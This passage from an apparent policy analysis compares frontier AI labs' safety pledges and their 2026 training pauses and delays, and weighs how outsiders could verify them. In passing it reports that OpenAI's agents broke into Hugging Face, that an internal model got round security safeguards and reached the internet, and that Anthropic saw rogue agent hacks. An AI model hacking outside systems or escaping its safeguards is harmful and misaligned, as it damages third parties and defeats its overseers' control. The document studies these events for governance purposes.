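In the two-laboratory game, a pause by one laboratory always does some good, because it cuts each laboratory's expected loss from 2d to d. Anthropic's argument needs the further assumption that its presence at the frontier reduces the danger from other developers' models by more than its own models add. This could be true if, for example, its rivals adopt its research. But Anthropic is badly placed to judge this impartially, and any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make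 the same argument.

The game suggests a better reason for making the promise conditional. If Quill knows that Larkspur will wait whatever happens, Quill can get 4 − d by racing alone. When d is below 2, that is more than the 2 it would get under a common rule, so Quill has no reason to accept the rule. A laboratory that waits only if others do keeps some bargaining power.

Critics of version 3.0 objected that under it Anthropic mostly collects information about danger and remains free to keep training stronger models. The policy's new Frontier Safety Roadmaps contain public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The requirements for Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months, are somewhat stricter. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer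 must also comment publicly on any heavily redacted report about a highly capable model. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but the policy rules out anyone with a financial interest in the company.

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, makes a harsher complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It argues that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a fair description of how the pledge would work without a law, but it is also an argument for a law, which Anthropic says it wants.

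Anthropic's revisions affect more than its own conduct. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. But thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law. The state therefore probably could not fine Anthropic for departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

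Anthropic's 2023 policy named tests whose results would force a pause. In November, Amodei made a much vaguer promise, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. A pause would now depend on the company's leaders changing their minds, and thezvi doubts that they would notice in time.

### How well have companies kept their promises?

Most other developers never made a promise as specific as Anthropic's first one. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights. Nine more companies joined later.

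Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

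These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Developers have good reason to keep details of their security private, so a zero doesn't prove that a company's model weights were easy to steal. A high score doesn't guarantee safety either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a year after the company ranked first.

Companies made more demanding commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and a few others that joined later, promised to publish safety frameworks defining what level of risk they considered intolerable before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

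Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' published safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any framework put a number on the risk the company would tolerate or specified the capability level at which it would pause.

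The researchers graded the quality of the companies' promises against a demanding standard that the companies had not agreed to, so a company can get a poor grade and still keep its word. But a company cannot easily break a promise to pause if it never says when it would pause. Anthropic's version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which made no exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic could reply that the commitment lets each company set its own limits and take the wider situation into account.

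Neither study shows what happens when a promise costs a lot of money, but an earlier case does. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team responsible never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The promise was specific, but outsiders could not check it until people who knew what had happened talked to a journalist.

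### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 OpenAI did more than its record suggested it would. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face break-in and to early findings that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber ability. The two-week pause applied to models OpenAI was preparing for release. The company used the time to secure its research systems, try to break its own safeguards and expand its monitoring.

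The company also postponed its largest planned training run. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with a competitor that was not slowing down, much as in the game. But OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August, and it began releasing Astra the next week.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training, because it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. Siddiqui also reports that Altman had told staff about the possibility of coordinating a slowdown with rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult.

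OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard reports that it followed an incident in which an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet, and that OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively. Business Today reports that Brockman told an interviewer OpenAI had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects that year, during a security sprint after the Hugging Face incident.

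At the end of September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says the company wanted to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up the income from a new product, though it could still sell the previous version of Astra. Outsiders could check this decision more easily than the others because customers could see that the model was not on sale, though not whether OpenAI's staff were still using it.

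All these decisions followed trouble with OpenAI's own models. In the game, both laboratories suffer the loss d, but a company whose agents have just attacked somebody also risks lawsuits, official inquiries and angry customers, and it bears those losses alone. It may therefore slow down even if it thinks the danger to the world is fairly small. The August pause is a partial exception, because OpenAI was also responding to test results on Astra that pointed to harm before it happened.

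Altman has since argued that frameworks like the Responsible Scaling Policy dealt mainly with the release of finished models. That doesn't fit Anthropic's first policy, which required precautions before training as well as before release. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. A written safety case for each such run would give an auditor something definite to check.

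### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents that it disclosed in late July. It announced the pause only afterwards, around the end of August. Anthropic had already kept Mythos from general release from February to June. Amodei later said that the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

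On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It may wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. This delay is a better test of its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because Amodei said that no incident, and no credible fear of one, had prompted it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

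Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be about half its lead. But the real loss is probably less than six weeks. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that, according to Amodei's footnote, smaller-scale work continues and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

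Delaying training did not have to hurt current sales either. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it was holding back some newer models until it could better detect misuse. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though index funds had to buy them that day.

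The 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successors causes less delay. If researchers work at 80% of full speed with the previous model, as assumed earlier, they lose 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of work per generation. The wait may be most useful as a test of whether a longer one, like the one Amodei wants in law, would be practical.

| Decision | Length | Main cost | What continued | Who outside could check |
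|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Delayed training | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Only someone with access to OpenAI's records |
| OpenAI's September pause | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Ground lost to competitors | Service to customers | Only someone with access to OpenAI's records |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Income from a new model | Sales of the earlier Astra | Anyone could see that it was not on sale |
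| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks | Delayed training | Training that the pause did not cover | Only someone with access to Anthropic's records |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Part of its lead; staff time | Smaller-scale work and product releases | An evaluator with the old schedule and computing logs |
| Anthropic's wait | 14 days per frontier model | About three days' research, on the assumption above | Safety work; research with older models | An evaluator who can see what the new model is doing |

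### A delay from a date nobody knew

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can tell whether Anthropic's delay happened. The company had never published the November date, it alone will know when pretraining starts, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic could therefore present a project that was already late as a sacrifice.

There is some evidence that the delay is real. In the document it filed for its share sale on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently postponed the pretraining of a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights. A company that lies to investors in such a document can face legal action, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei announced it as a step towards pacing. Pacing may have been his reason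 all along, but the announcement required no further sacrifice from the company.

Embedded evaluators could check much more. They could read the schedule as it stood before the decision and see whether the data, code and chips were ready for a November start. If the chips were not due until January, Anthropic gave up nothing. The evaluators could later check computing logs to see when pretraining began. METR's staff were well placed to do this, since they were at work from 12 August to 29 October on a review of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The company must have made the decision around that time.

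Amodei says an evaluator could judge whether work done with the new model during the 14-day wait was really safety research. Tech Trenches replies that his essay doesn't say anyone will check the wait or publish a record of it.

Evaluators would find it harder to determine what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Managers might have postponed the run in December anyway because of a technical problem, and evaluators could not tell from any log whether they would have.

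Evaluators can also check only what the company shows them. thezvi says developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its autumn review. In September, Amodei conceded a similar problem with the company's own safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

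A developer could make its next delay easier to believe by giving evaluators its training schedule every few months, before it knows whether it will want to postpone a run. If it then announced a delay, the evaluators could publish the old and new dates. Rivals would learn roughly when a training run was due to start, but Anthropic has already disclosed that information for January.
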